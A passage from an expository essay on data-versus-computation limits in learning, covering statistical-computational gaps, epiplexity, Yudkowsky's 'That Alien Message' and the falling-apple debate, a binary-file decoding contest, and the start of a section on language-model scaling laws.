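Similar gaps appear in many statistical problems. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, 2026) lists examples, including finding communities in networks and finding a few important variables among very many. In these problems, a real computer can need many more observations than information theory requires.

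Nobody has proved that the gaps are unavoidable, but two main kinds of evidence suggest they are. One is a reduction, a proof that a fast solution to one problem would give a fast solution to a second problem, for which people have long failed to find one. The second problem is often noisy parity, and *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) still uses its assumed difficulty in this way. A reduction rules out every fast algorithm for the first problem, but only if the second is as hard as assumed.

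The other kind of evidence is a proof that a whole family of algorithms fails. Such a proof needs no assumption about hardness, but an algorithm outside the family may succeed. One such family can use only averages over the data and has to tolerate small errors in them. To learn parities, even from accurate records, these algorithms need exponentially many averages or exponentially precise ones, though simple elimination solves the problem easily. Maleki and colleagues give another example, in which the task is to recover a pattern in a four-dimensional table with *p* entries along each side. The bounds for averaging methods suggested that fast algorithms would need about *p*³ or *p*⁴ samples, depending on the table's symmetry, but a known fast method needs only about *p*². If *p* is 100, that is 10,000 samples rather than a million or more.

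The labels "compute-limited" and "data-limited" are hard to apply in a gap. For example, a learner might have 1,000 noisy parity examples and one day on the desktop computer. Ten per cent more of either resource would hardly change its chance of success. About 365 times as much computing would probably be enough, and so would 200,000 times as many examples. Which shortage matters more depends on how much the extra computing and the extra examples would cost.

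### More data in place of computing

The parity learner used extra examples to avoid a long search. Theorists have looked for problems in which every fast learner provably needs more data than a learner with unlimited computing power.

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) credits Scott Decatur, Oded Goldreich and Dana Ron (2000) with the first result showing that a fast learner can need more examples than a learner with unlimited computing power. Decatur and his colleagues constructed a set of rules that an unlimited learner can learn from a small number of examples, while a fast learner needs many more but can learn the rules once it has them. Their proof assumes that certain cryptographic methods are secure. These methods rely on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, so a few examples can determine a secret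 without giving a fast learner any practical way to recover it.

Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz objected that rules built from one-way functions are artificial, and proved a trade-off for a more natural kind, the halfspace rule, in *More data speeds up training time in learning halfspaces over sparse vectors* (2013). Suppose a program has to predict whether someone will click on an advertisement from a search query of at most three words. A halfspace rule gives each word a weight, adds the weights of the words in the query and predicts a click if the total exceeds a threshold. In the formal problem, each case has *n* features, of which at most three are non-zero, and each non-zero feature is 1 or −1.

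The labels don't have to follow any such rule exactly. The learner only has to come within ε of the best rule's error rate. Without a time limit, it needs about *n*/ε² examples. Daniely and colleagues give a fast algorithm that needs about *n*²/ε², up to logarithmic factors. With 10,000 words and ε at 0.1, ignoring constants, the learner needs a million examples without a time limit and ten billion with the fast algorithm.

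A much simpler fast method replaces the search with more data. The learner makes a table of every possible query and fills in the most common label for each, without looking for weights that fit all the data at once. But it learns nothing about one query from another, so it needs about *n*³/ε² examples, or 100 trillion in this case.

Daniely and colleagues' proof that a fast learner cannot manage with *n*/ε² examples depends on a conjecture by Uriel Feige about random lists of conditions on *n* yes-or-no variables. Each condition names three variables and rules out one of their eight combined settings. With more than about six conditions per variable, there is almost certainly no setting that meets them all. Feige conjectured that no fast program can reliably distinguish such random lists from lists in which some setting meets nearly all the conditions, even if the number of conditions per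 variable is a much larger constant. Daniely and colleagues show how to turn the conditions into training examples so that a setting of the variables corresponds to a halfspace rule. A fast learner that needed only *n*/ε² examples could then distinguish the two kinds of list, because its error would be low when some setting meets nearly all the conditions and high when the list is random.

Under a stronger assumption, which extends Feige's conjecture to lists where the number of conditions per variable grows almost as fast as the square root of *n*, even *n*^1.499/ε² examples are too few. The best algorithm that Daniely and colleagues cite starts to work when that number reaches about the square root of *n*, so the stronger assumption amounts to supposing that nobody will find a much better algorithm. If it is false, the known gap could shrink or disappear.

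Blanc and colleagues use more widely accepted assumptions. They start from satisfiability puzzles, in which the solver has to set *n* yes-or-no variables to meet a list of conditions. These puzzles belong to NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and are as hard as any problem in that class. Most computer scientists believe that no fast program solves all of them.

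In this construction, each rule belongs to one puzzle. A useful example gives the whole puzzle and one bit of its encoded solution. The encoding is an error-correcting code, which makes the solution longer so that a program can fill in missing bits. A learner with unlimited computing power needs only one useful example, because it can solve the puzzle by trying every setting. A fast learner can collect examples until it has most of the encoded solution and then fill in the rest, which takes a number of examples proportional to *n*.

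If fast programs cannot solve all such puzzles, even with random choices, then no fast learner can succeed with a number of examples proportional to log *n*. A stronger assumption, the randomised exponential time hypothesis, says that the hardest puzzles take exponentially long. Under it, a learner with fewer than some fixed fraction of *n* examples also takes exponentially long, but with a constant factor more examples it can finish in time proportional to *n*. However, this problem was designed so that extra examples gradually reveal the solution, which most real data sets do not do.

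Chandrasekaran and Jordan (2012), in *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs via Convex Relaxation*, plot each algorithm's running time against the number of samples it needs to reach a fixed error. A vertical line marks the fewest samples with which any method could reach that error, and a horizontal line marks the shortest possible running time. An algorithm is not worth using if another needs both less time and fewer samples. The remaining algorithms form a curve on which running time falls as samples increase, then levels off. Beyond that point, it is faster to discard extra data, because reading it would take more time than it saved.

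Chandrasekaran and Jordan study how having more data can reduce the computation needed to remove noise from signals. Their method is like locating a walker who is somewhere on a tangle of paths in a park. Averaging several noisy position readings and finding the nearest point on a path gives a good estimate, but that point may be slow to compute because the paths are tangled. Finding the nearest point inside the park's rectangular boundary is much faster, but it uses less of what is known about the walker, so it needs more readings for the same accuracy. In several of their examples, increasing the amount of data by a constant factor allows a much faster algorithm.

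They prove how long particular methods take, not that the slower algorithms are unavoidable, so they need no hardness conjecture. Someone could still find a faster method that needs fewer samples. Their examples also cover only one kind of problem and one way of simplifying an algorithm.

### Three sources of error

Theorists can also divide a learner's error according to where it arises. In Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (2007), the usual analysis of error from the choice of model and from limited data gains a third part, error from stopping a calculation early. Bottou sets out the complete sum in a later talk. Let *E*(*f*) be the expected error of a rule *f*. Let *f*\* be the best possible rule, *f*ꜰ the best rule that the chosen kind of model can express, *f*ₙ the rule of that kind that best fits the *n* examples, and *g* the rule that the computer has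 found when it stops. Then

*E*(*g*) − *E*(*f*\*) = [*E*(*f*ꜰ) − *E*(*f*\*)] + [*E*(*f*ₙ) − *E*(*f*ꜰ)] + [*E*(*g*) − *E*(*f*ₙ)]

The three brackets are the approximation error, the estimation error and the optimisation error. If the four rules are wrong on 2, 5, 9 and 10 per cent of new cases respectively, the approximation error is 3 percentage points, the estimation error 4 and the optimisation error 1. More examples would mainly reduce the estimation error, and a longer calculation would reduce the optimisation error. A more flexible model would reduce the approximation error, but it would usually take more computing and might increase the estimation error.

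Bottou and Bousquet call learning small-scale when it is limited by the number of examples and large-scale when it is limited by computing time. In small-scale learning, the learner should use all the examples and finish the calculation. In large-scale learning, the best plan may be to stop the calculation early in order to process more examples. By this definition, a trillion words of text can be a small-scale problem for someone with enough computers, and a few thousand records can be a large-scale one if the analysis is slow enough.

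The source of an error does not always show whether more data or more computing power would reduce it. The parity learner with 1,000 examples has almost no estimation error, because the rule that best fits them is almost certainly the right one. If it runs out of time before finding that rule, it can only guess, so it will be wrong on about half of the noisy records rather than the unavoidable quarter. The extra 25 percentage points are all optimisation error, yet 200 million examples would remove them with very little computing.

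### Epiplexity

The usual measures of information assume an observer with unlimited computing power. Finzi and colleagues propose epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity, which measures how much structure a learner can find in data with limited computing time.

The definition uses a two-part description of the data. The first part is a program that assigns a probability to every possible data set, and the second is the data themselves, encoded so that likely data sets take fewer bits. If program *P* gives the data *X* a probability of *P*(*X*), an efficient code takes about log₂(1/*P*(*X*)) bits. Let |*P*| be the program's length in bits. Among all programs that can calculate these probabilities and generate samples within *T* steps, Finzi and colleagues choose the one that minimises

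|*P*| + the average of log₂(1/*P*(*X*))

Epiplexity is the length of the chosen program, and it measures the structure that the observer can use. Time-bounded entropy is the average length of the encoded data, and it measures what still looks random to the observer. A million fair coin flips have an entropy of about a million bits and almost no epiplexity, because the best program is a short one that gives heads and tails equal chances. A million alternating zeros and ones have very little of either.

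The time limit matters most for a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a much longer string. Any polynomial-time test must have only a negligible advantage over guessing when it tries to tell this string from truly random bits. Suppose the output has *n* bits, and let ε be the largest advantage any such test can have. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for polynomial-time observers, the entropy of the output is at least *n* − 2 − *n*ε bits and the epiplexity is at most a constant plus *n*ε. They assume that such generators exist, which nobody has proved, although much of modern cryptography relies on it.

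Suppose a generator stretches a 128-bit seed into a string of a million bits, and everyone knows the generator but not the seed. An observer with unlimited computing power can run the generator on all of the possible seeds, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and discard those that don't match the bits seen so far. After 160 bits, only the right seed will almost certainly be left, and the observer can then predict the remaining 999,840 bits perfectly. For this observer, the whole string contains only 128 bits of uncertainty.

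A computer that tested a billion billion seeds a second would take 11 trillion years to try every 128-bit seed. If no shortcut exists, a realistic observer can do no better than guess each bit, even after seeing 999,999 of them. If ε is one in a billion, the theorem implies an entropy of at least about 999,998 bits. The theorem concerns how difficulty grows with the length of the seed, so applying it to exactly 128 bits also requires assuming that this particular generator is secure.

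Neither more output from the same seed nor ten per cent more computing would help this observer, whereas the parity learner could use extra examples to avoid a search. But telling the observer the 128-bit seed would make the whole string predictable. A small amount of the right data can therefore help more than any feasible amount of computing or any amount of the wrong data.

Finzi and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which the search was barely feasible. They used a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. A fixed rule sets each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict the state of a 32-cell row after four steps, with the starting values of some cells hidden. The loss approached the best possible value, one bit per hidden cell, but the computing needed to reach it grew exponentially with the number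 of hidden cells.

Finzi and colleagues also estimated epiplexity for ordinary data, using models of up to 160 million parameters (adjustable numbers). Text had the most, followed by records of chess games, and small photographs had the least. More than 99 per cent of the information in the photographs, mostly the exact values of pixels, was random to these models. The estimates are rough, since their two methods typically give results that differ several-fold, though they usually rank data sets in a similar order.

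With unlimited computing, the amount of data limits how much structure, or epiplexity, a model can extract. Finzi and colleagues derive this from fitted formulas in which part of the loss falls as the amount of data raised to the power −β. As computing grows, the estimated epiplexity of a data set of *D* tokens approaches a limit proportional to *D* raised to the power 1 − β. If β is 0.3, ten times as much text raises that limit about fivefold. The derivation assumes that the formulas still hold at far larger amounts of computing than anyone has tested.

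### Whether computing can create information

Finzi and colleagues claim that computing can create information, which seems to contradict the data processing inequality. They mention AlphaZero, which started with only the rules of chess and became superhuman at the game by playing against itself. By standard measures, it gained almost no information, because a short program could reproduce everything it learned.

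A pseudorandom generator stretches a random seed of *k* bits into a longer output of *n* bits. To a polynomial-time observer, the output provably has almost *n* − *k* bits more entropy than the seed, so stretching 128 bits to a million seems to create about 999,870 bits. But these bits are only unpredictability, and the epiplexity (the structure such an observer can learn) hardly changes. Someone who has the seed gains no entropy from the output, because they could run the generator themselves.

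Other experiments with cellular automata provide evidence that computing can create useful structure. Finzi and colleagues ran three rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. One rule produced simple repeating patterns, which the models learned almost at once. Another produced results that looked random, and the models made no progress. The third, rule 54, produced moving shapes that collide in regular ways. The models kept improving on it with more computing power, and the estimated epiplexity was high.

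An observer with unlimited computing power would not need to learn about the moving shapes, because it could apply the rule 48 times. In a further experiment with rule 54, Finzi and colleagues compared models that predicted the final row directly with models that could work through the intermediate steps. With little computing power, the direct models did better and acquired more and more structure. Above a certain amount of computing power, the step-by-step models suddenly did better and the estimated epiplexity fell sharply, probably because these models had found the short rule. Some of the structure that a limited learner acquires therefore substitutes for calculations it cannot carry out.

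The results are consistent with the data processing inequality, which limits what an observer with unlimited computing power could infer about some fact *W* from the data. Epiplexity instead measures what an observer with limited computing power can extract and use. Computing can greatly increase this amount by working out consequences of what the learner already has, such as the factors of a large number or a strong move in a chess position. It cannot provide evidence about a fact on which the data have no bearing. For example, the rules of chess determine the best move in every position, but analyzing them cannot show who won a particular game.

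Many scientific questions fall between these cases, because scientists can only use the data to answer them by making an assumption that may be wrong. In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate where an unseen planet should be, and observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position. He later explained an irregularity in Mercury's orbit by proposing unseen matter closer to the Sun. Astronomers searched there for decades for a planet they called Vulcan, but it does not exist. Newton's law of gravity was slightly wrong, and the error mattered for Mercury. More calculation based on that law would only have produced a more precise prediction of Vulcan's position.

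## Thought experiments about a mind with few observations

Le Verrier trusted Newton's law, so he explained an irregularity in Mercury's orbit by predicting a planet that doesn't exist. A more capable mind might have doubted the law instead, and perhaps found Einstein's replacement decades earlier from the same irregularity. Nobody can yet test how much such a mind would infer from a handful of observations, so people have argued about it using thought experiments. The best known is *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher known for early warnings about the dangers of AI.

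### Half a megabyte from the stars

In the story, the average person has an IQ of 140 on today's scale, and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night some of the stars begin to change, one a second, each becoming exactly 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer. Astronomers record the changes as a string of bits. The flickering stops after about seven weeks, and the whole message is 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte.

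The scientists quickly find the message's layout. Successive groups of 32 bits resemble each other (the first two differ in only 7 bits), and the sequence roughly repeats after 512 groups. The message is therefore a grid of 256 rows with 512 groups in each, for a total of 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits. This step is realistic. The message that the Arecibo radio telescope sent into space in 1974 had 1,679 bits, which is 23 × 73, so a recipient who tried rectangles would find very few that fit. Science News' *Here's how we could begin decoding an alien message using math* (2023) describes a mathematical method for finding the number and size of a message's dimensions by looking for order in its bits.

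Working out what the grid depicts takes much longer. A new grid arrives every ten years, and scientists study each one until the next arrives.

| Grid | What it adds |
|---|---|
| First | Two theories survive years of debate: the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, or it encodes a cellular automaton |
| Second | Small movements that fit the five-dimensional theory within 128 bits and rule out the leading automaton theories |
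| Third | Accelerations, which force a major change in the equations of motion |
| Fourth | Very little |
| Fifth to seventh | Almost exactly what the equations predict |

To avoid theories that fit only the bits already seen, the scientists show brilliant students the top 32 rows of a grid, let them form a theory, and test it on the other 224 rows. By the third grid, the scientists have worked out most of another universe's laws of motion from 12.6 million bits, or 1.6 megabytes.

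The senders turn out to be not very intelligent aliens who are simulating our universe and trying to teach its inhabitants the word for "rock". Half a billion years pass for the humans during three of the aliens' days. The humans represent an AI that thinks much faster than its makers, so the decades they spend studying between grids stand for a huge amount of computing on each observation.

Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his sensory data efficiently. He accepts that each bit of data can provide at most one bit of information on average, but he thinks this limit is far above anything the people in the story achieve, and further still above ordinary human thinking. He compares it to the power of a supernova, which is also limited but still too great for a flame-retardant suit to protect anyone. He would bet, though not at extreme odds, that no superintelligence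 will come close to perfect efficiency either.

A learner that rules out half of its remaining hypotheses with each observation needs 30 observations to narrow a billion hypotheses down to one. A learner that rules out a quarter each time needs about 72. If human scientists use observations far less efficiently than either, a better mind could reach their conclusions from a small fraction of their data.

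The story is a good answer to the claim that a few megabytes of data is necessarily too little to support an elaborate theory. It is much weaker evidence that people would succeed, because Yudkowsky decided what the grids contained and which theory was right. His scientists also start with centuries of mathematics, a physics of their own, and a lifetime of seeing solid objects. Yudkowsky replies that minds from a different kind of universe would still have invented calculus, vector spaces and projections, because mathematicians develop such things for their own sake. That may well be true, but we have only observed mathematicians who grew up among solid objects.

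### Three frames of a falling apple

The most disputed passage concerns general relativity, Einstein's theory that gravity is a curvature of space and time. Yudkowsky wrote that a Bayesian superintelligence with a webcam would invent general relativity as a hypothesis "by the time it had seen ...". It might consider Newton's mechanics more likely, he wrote, but general relativity would still be "a hypothesis under direct consideration". He thought it might guess the theory from a single frame that showed a bent blade of grass.

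A machine needs at least three frames to detect acceleration, because it has to compare two changes of position. Suppose a webcam takes 30 frames a second and each pixel covers a millimetre. A falling apple then moves about 11 pixels further in each interval than in the one before. If each measured position is off by half a pixel, the estimate of the acceleration is typically off by about 11 per cent. The estimate would be in pixels per frame per frame, since the frames may not show how long a metre or a second is.

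A computational physicist who writes as titotal responded to the passage in the post *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), taking it to mean that the machine would assign a high probability to Newtonian gravity after three frames, and a fairly high one to general relativity after seeing an apple and some grass. The post acknowledges a weaker reading, in which the machine invents the equations while playing with mathematics, but titotal found this reading uninteresting because a monkey at a typewriter could also produce them.

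titotal grants that the earliest frames teach a lot. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, marks near its centre move further than marks near its edge, and some disappear at one side while others appear at the opposite side. A clever enough viewer could infer a solid object in three dimensions. After that the returns shrink quickly, because each new frame closely resembles what came before. Suppose the viewer's only remaining question is how fast the apple accelerates, and that it sees many films of the same fall, each with an independent error of the same size. The twenty-first film then adds about 0.035 bits to what the viewer knows about the acceleration, and the two-thousand-and-first adds about 0.0004. A sharper camera may not help either. In titotal's example, a 400-megapixel camera in a dark room with its lens cap on reveals no more than a toy camera would.

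### What the webcam would miss

In Newton's theory every mass attracts every other mass, with a force

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. A film of two apples shows them falling side by side at the same rate without approaching each other, which looks like evidence against such a force.

The gravitational force between apples is far too weak for a webcam to detect. For two 0.1-kilogram apples half a metre apart, Newton's law of gravitation gives a force of 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, so each apple accelerates at 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. titotal's post gives 2 × 10⁻¹² for both quantities, which makes its acceleration too small by a factor of more than ten. With the correct figure, apples alone in empty space would collide after about 30 hours instead of five days, and each would move 1.3 nanometres in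 ten seconds instead of about a tenth of a nanometre.

Even with the correction, the effect is too small for a webcam to detect. A distance of 1.3 nanometres is about a millionth of a pixel, and an apple dropped from 1.2 metres lands after half a second, by which time it has moved about 3 trillionths of a metre towards its neighbour. If each film measured that sideways movement with an independent error of a tenth of a millimetre, it would take roughly 900 trillion films to reduce the error of the average to the size of the movement, assuming the errors cancel. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, some seven billion times the gravitational force between the apples. Air flowing around two apples might also tend to draw them together, as titotal points out, and averaging cannot remove an error that always points the same way.

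The webcam records the apples' fall towards the Earth, but several explanations fit it. The ground might exert the same force on everything, objects might naturally accelerate downwards, or the camera might be aboard an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an unseen body about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture, with its centre millions of times further away. Nor could anyone tell from the film that the force falls with the square of the distance. Gravity at the top of a one-metre drop is weaker than at the bottom by 3.1 parts in ten million under an inverse-square law, and by 4.7 parts in ten million under an inverse-cube law. A webcam that measures acceleration to within 11 per cent cannot distinguish either from a constant force.

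General relativity is even harder to detect. For an apple near the ground, its predictions differ from Newton's by roughly one part in a billion. Astronomers found evidence for it in Mercury's orbit, which turns by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts (titotal gives 38, as Le Verrier did). They also found evidence in starlight, which bends by 1.75 arcseconds as it passes the Sun. Measuring these small fractions of a degree required telescopes and, for the starlight, a solar eclipse.

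titotal concludes that a scientist has to isolate the quantity in question. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between balls in a laboratory in the 1790s, but he needed a lead weight of about 160 kilograms, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. Nobody performs that experiment by accident in front of a webcam. A mind with the same data as human scientists could work much faster than they did, in titotal's view, but it could not do without the experiments.

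At the end of the post, the reader learns that both of its pictures, the apple and the grass, were computer graphics made by programs that contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. A machine that deduced general relativity from those pictures would have been wrong about the world that produced them. One commenter replied that the machine could still reason about what would follow if the pictures were real. Another argued that most pictures of real apples would include far more background detail. The artists had seen real apples, so the pictures carried some secondhand information about physics, but separating it from the artists' choices would be very difficult.

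### Short laws and long connecting rules

Several readers defended parts of Yudkowsky's argument, although one of the most persistent declined to defend the three-frame claim itself. This reader pointed out that Newton's and Einstein's theories predict almost the same force between ordinary objects, so observing that force favours neither theory. How the learner ranks the two theories then depends on which it considers simpler. titotal answered that Newton's takes fewer symbols and less code, and that a programmer simulating a falling apple would use an even simpler rule, a constant downward force.

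The reader objected that this confuses two kinds of simplicity. A theory can be short to state but very laborious to calculate with, and a Solomonoff-style prior penalises only length. Einstein's equations fit on one line:

*R*μν − ½*Rg*μν + Λ*g*μν = κ*T*μν

The left side of Einstein's equations describes the curvature of space and time, and the right side describes matter and energy. But *R*μν abbreviates a long expression, and titotal replied that the equations become ugly when written in full. The shortest statement of the theory depends on which ideas the learner already has, much as the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. A mind that already knew the geometry of curved spaces well could state the theory briefly. titotal eventually agreed that general relativity might count as the simpler theory for someone who knew what Einstein knew about electricity, light and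 motion, but not for a machine that had seen only three pictures.

Another commenter noted that Einstein was confident in general relativity before astronomers confirmed it, and that Leibniz had raised vaguely similar objections to Newton's ideas about space two centuries earlier without much data. Einstein's success is evidence that a mind can go far with few new observations when it already has many. He had Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, careful measurements showing that different materials fall at the same rate, and the known discrepancy in Mercury's orbit.

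A different commenter guessed that the basic laws of physics would fit into less than a kilobyte of computer code, while a few pictures can supply a couple of megabytes of data. Three frames would contain far more bits than a learner needs to pick out the laws, if only the laws' length mattered. But the laws do not by themselves predict the colour of any pixel. The learner also needs rules that connect the laws to its observations, covering where the camera is, how its lens and sensor work, and why there is an apple in front of it. These *bridge rules*, as philosophers of AI call them, may take many more bits than the laws.

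Bridge rules matter because a learner can often simplify the laws by complicating the rules, or the reverse. Suppose an apple drops 1, then 3, then 5 centimetres between successive frames. It may be accelerating while the camera takes frames at equal intervals, or falling at a constant speed while the intervals grow in the ratio 1 to 3 to 5. Constant speed is the simpler law, but it requires a more complicated rule for the camera's timing. A learner that judges theories by the total length of their laws and rules could choose the wrong laws because they allow simpler rules. A steadily rolling ball or a wall clock in the same frames would expose the mistake.

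Some rough figures show why three frames may be too few. Suppose the bridge rules take one megabyte, or 8.4 million bits. Three uncompressed frames of 640 by 480 pixels, at 24 bits a pixel, contain 22 million bits. If ordinary compression shrinks them to a tenth of that, a program that stores the compressed frames and prints them needs about 2.2 million bits. This program is much shorter than any physical theory with a megabyte of bridge rules, so a simplicity prior favours it, although it explains nothing. With more film, the storage program grows but the bridge rules don't, so the prior may eventually favour the physical theory. The commenter who guessed a kilobyte for the laws thought that a few megabytes might cover the bridge rules and that a gigabyte of video might be enough. Nobody in the discussion calculated any of these figures, and the true length of the bridge rules is unknown.

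### Listing a theory, ranking it and using it

Much of the dispute comes from treating three achievements as one. A machine might have general relativity on its list of hypotheses, rank it near the top, or know enough to rely on the theory when it acts.

Listing possible theories takes computing power but no observations. If a computer wrote out every program of up to a kilobyte, the list would include general relativity, if the theory is that short, along with about 10²⁴⁶⁶ other programs. No real machine could finish such a list, so Yudkowsky's claim is only interesting if the machine reaches the theory early. His phrase "under direct consideration" suggests he thinks it would. The way Einstein began lends this some support. In 1907 he noticed that a person in a closed, accelerating box would see everything fall at the same rate, just as on Earth, and this led him towards general relativity.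 The spaceship in titotal's rival explanation of the webcam film is close to the same idea. A mind that knew enough mathematics might follow it to Einstein's theory after very few frames.

The frames alone could not make general relativity more likely relative to its nearest rivals. If a constant force, Newton's law and Einstein's law all predict the same pixels, the film leaves their relative odds where the prior put them. titotal is therefore right that three frames cannot establish Newton's or Einstein's theory of gravity, and Yudkowsky does not say that they can.

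How much a machine must know to act depends on the task. It needs only the apple's acceleration to catch it, and all the surviving theories give the same answer, so it need not choose between them. One commenter made a similar point about a machine that keeps millions of weighted hypotheses in memory and acts on what most of them predict. A satellite navigation system does require a choice between the theories, because the clocks on its satellites gain about 38 millionths of a second a day relative to clocks on the ground, mainly because gravity is weaker in orbit. Light travels 11 kilometres in 38 millionths of a second. An engineer who had only the film of the apple would have no reason to correct for the clocks' gain.

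### Learning from nothing

A different criticism applies to any mind that starts without knowledge, however good its data. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* (2023), written under a pseudonym by a computer scientist who had worked on AI at Amazon and Google Brain, argues that the apple debate assumes an impossible machine, one that is superintelligent but knows nothing about the world. It argues that such a machine is impossible because intelligence consists largely of stored abstractions, meaning patterns and concepts that a mind has already worked out and can reuse.

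The argument distinguishes between the most that anyone could infer from a given set of data and what a real system can infer in practice. If someone with three siblings tells you the sex of two, no amount of thought will reveal the sex of the third. But even when the data do determine an answer, finding it takes steps, some of which depend on earlier ones. A child cannot learn to raise numbers to powers before learning to multiply. A system can skip a step only if it already has the result, so one that starts with no knowledge has to go through them all.

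A designer could try to make up for scarce observations by building assumptions that suit the task into a network, as engineers did with image-recognition networks that examine a small window of the picture at a time. The author argues that such assumptions are also knowledge. A network whose random starting values happened to match those of a fully trained one would contain all of the trained network's knowledge without having learned any of it. Since such a match is too unlikely to count on, the knowledge has to come from a designer, from evolution or from earlier learning.

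This argument is persuasive about where knowledge comes from, but it does not show how long learning must take. The author admits having no precise definition of "slow", and allows in a footnote that discovering gravity might take few steps once the minimum data are available. The main illustration, the travelling salesman problem, is also less discouraging than the post suggests, because a problem that is intractable in general can still be manageable in the cases that matter. The task is to find the shortest route through a list of cities. Trying every route through 200 cities is infeasible, but mathematicians have found provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of points in particular cases, and a route within a few per cent of the shortest is usually good enough.

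The argument counts steps of processing, so it also doesn't show that a beginner must be short of observations. One commenter asked whether a machine studying the webcam frames might play millions of games of Go against itself, if that helped. The author replied that this would count as a lot of processing. That is true, but the games, like AlphaZero's games of chess, would provide no observations of the world. The argument therefore supports a minimum amount of computing better than it supports a minimum amount of data, although the author concludes that training requires a lot of both.

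Commenters also asked how much built-in knowledge a good learner needs. Human DNA has about three billion letters at two bits each, so it can hold at most about 750 megabytes of built-in knowledge. The author was surprised that the figure was so low, and replied that turning DNA into a person also uses information in the living cell and in the mother's body. One generous guess for a newborn was 10 gigabytes. A learner might therefore start with a fairly compact prior and still learn quickly, though evolution took a very long time to produce ours.

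### A contest to decode a real file

Thought experiments can show that an argument depends on a hidden assumption, as titotal's computer-generated apple did, or that a supposedly absurd conclusion is at least consistent. They cannot measure how often real minds succeed, because the person who invents the case also decides the outcome. In June 2022, after an argument on LessWrong about whether people could work out the meaning of an unfamiliar binary file, a member of the forum ran a small real test based on Yudkowsky's story.

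Contestants received a 16,760-byte file, about a thirtieth the size of one of the grids in *That Alien Message*. The only description was a playful story about a friend at NASA. The contestants had about two weeks to find the process that had generated the file, preferably as a short program. They could work together and publish every clue they found.

Someone soon noticed a pattern with a period of eight bytes, in which every eighth byte had one of only four values. That is typical of double-precision floating point, the usual way to store decimal numbers in 64 bits. Read this way, the file became 2,095 numbers between about −4 and 4.2, beginning with 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5. Contestants saw that some numbers were half of an earlier one, and that many came in pairs that differed only in sign.

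One contestant worked out the rest two days after the start. The program begins with a list of three numbers, 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5, and adds to the list as it reads through it. At each step it looks at the next two numbers. If either is larger than 2, ignoring signs, it adds half of the first one to the end of the list and moves forward one place. Otherwise it adds three numbers to the end, the product of the two plus 1 and their difference in each order, and moves forward two places. The first two steps therefore add 0.65 and 1.05, which are half of 1.3 and half of 2.1. The third step uses −0.5 and 0.65 to add 0.675, −1.15 and 1.15. The contestant's version, about a dozen lines long, reproduced the file exactly.

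The organiser counted this as a point in favour of intelligence, but thought the puzzle had been too easy. The contestants knew the number format from their own computers, and the winner said that reading the file this way had saved a lot of time. They also knew that a short program had produced the file, and they had its complete output from the beginning, whereas a scientist usually has a few noisy measurements of a much larger system. The result somewhat supports Yudkowsky's general view, since it shows that well-prepared people can find a short rule in 16 kilobytes very quickly, but it is little evidence about minds without that preparation.

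One sceptic in the earlier argument had specifically excluded simple encodings and was disappointed by the choice of format. The sceptic's example was a megabyte of readings from a machine. Anyone can find regularities in such a file and compress it, but a number in it might be a distance in metres, or a voltage that can be converted to a temperature only with a table stored elsewhere. Someone could predict the next reading well without learning that it represented a temperature.

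The organiser of a harder sequel, *Challenge* (2022), generated a file with a program that was about as long as the original and took nearly ten minutes to run, using only whole-number arithmetic and basic programming operations. The organiser would have been "shocked if anyone solved this one", and wanted to show that people generally find it extremely hard to recover even fairly simple programs from their output. In the original puzzle, each number depended in a simple way on one or two earlier numbers that were easy to identify. A reader who advised on future puzzles wanted every layer of a message to contain some recognisable regularity, arguing that aliens trying to communicate would put it there. The senders in Yudkowsky's story were also trying to be understood, which made their grids easier to decode than a film of the same objects made by someone who didn't care about being understood.

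## Scaling laws and the supply of text

Nobody knows of a short program that generates the text on the web, like the one that generated the contest file, so researchers run experiments to find out what language models can learn from that text. They train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fit a formula, known as a scaling law, to the losses. They use the formula to estimate how much of a model's loss comes from being too small and how much from being trained on too little text.

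### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations. For each token, making the prediction takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. A fixed amount of computation can therefore be used to train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot.

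In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls smoothly and predictably as models grow. They advised spending most new computing power on model size, so that a developer with ten times as much computing power would make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

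Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded instead that model size and training text should grow in roughly equal proportion, each as about the square root of computing power. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split between size and text in three ways, all of which supported this conclusion. First, they trained models of each size for four different lengths of time and noted which had the lowest loss at each level of computing. Second, they fixed nine computing budgets and varied the model size, and found that a model could be too large for its budget as well as too small. Third, they fitted a formula to all the results.

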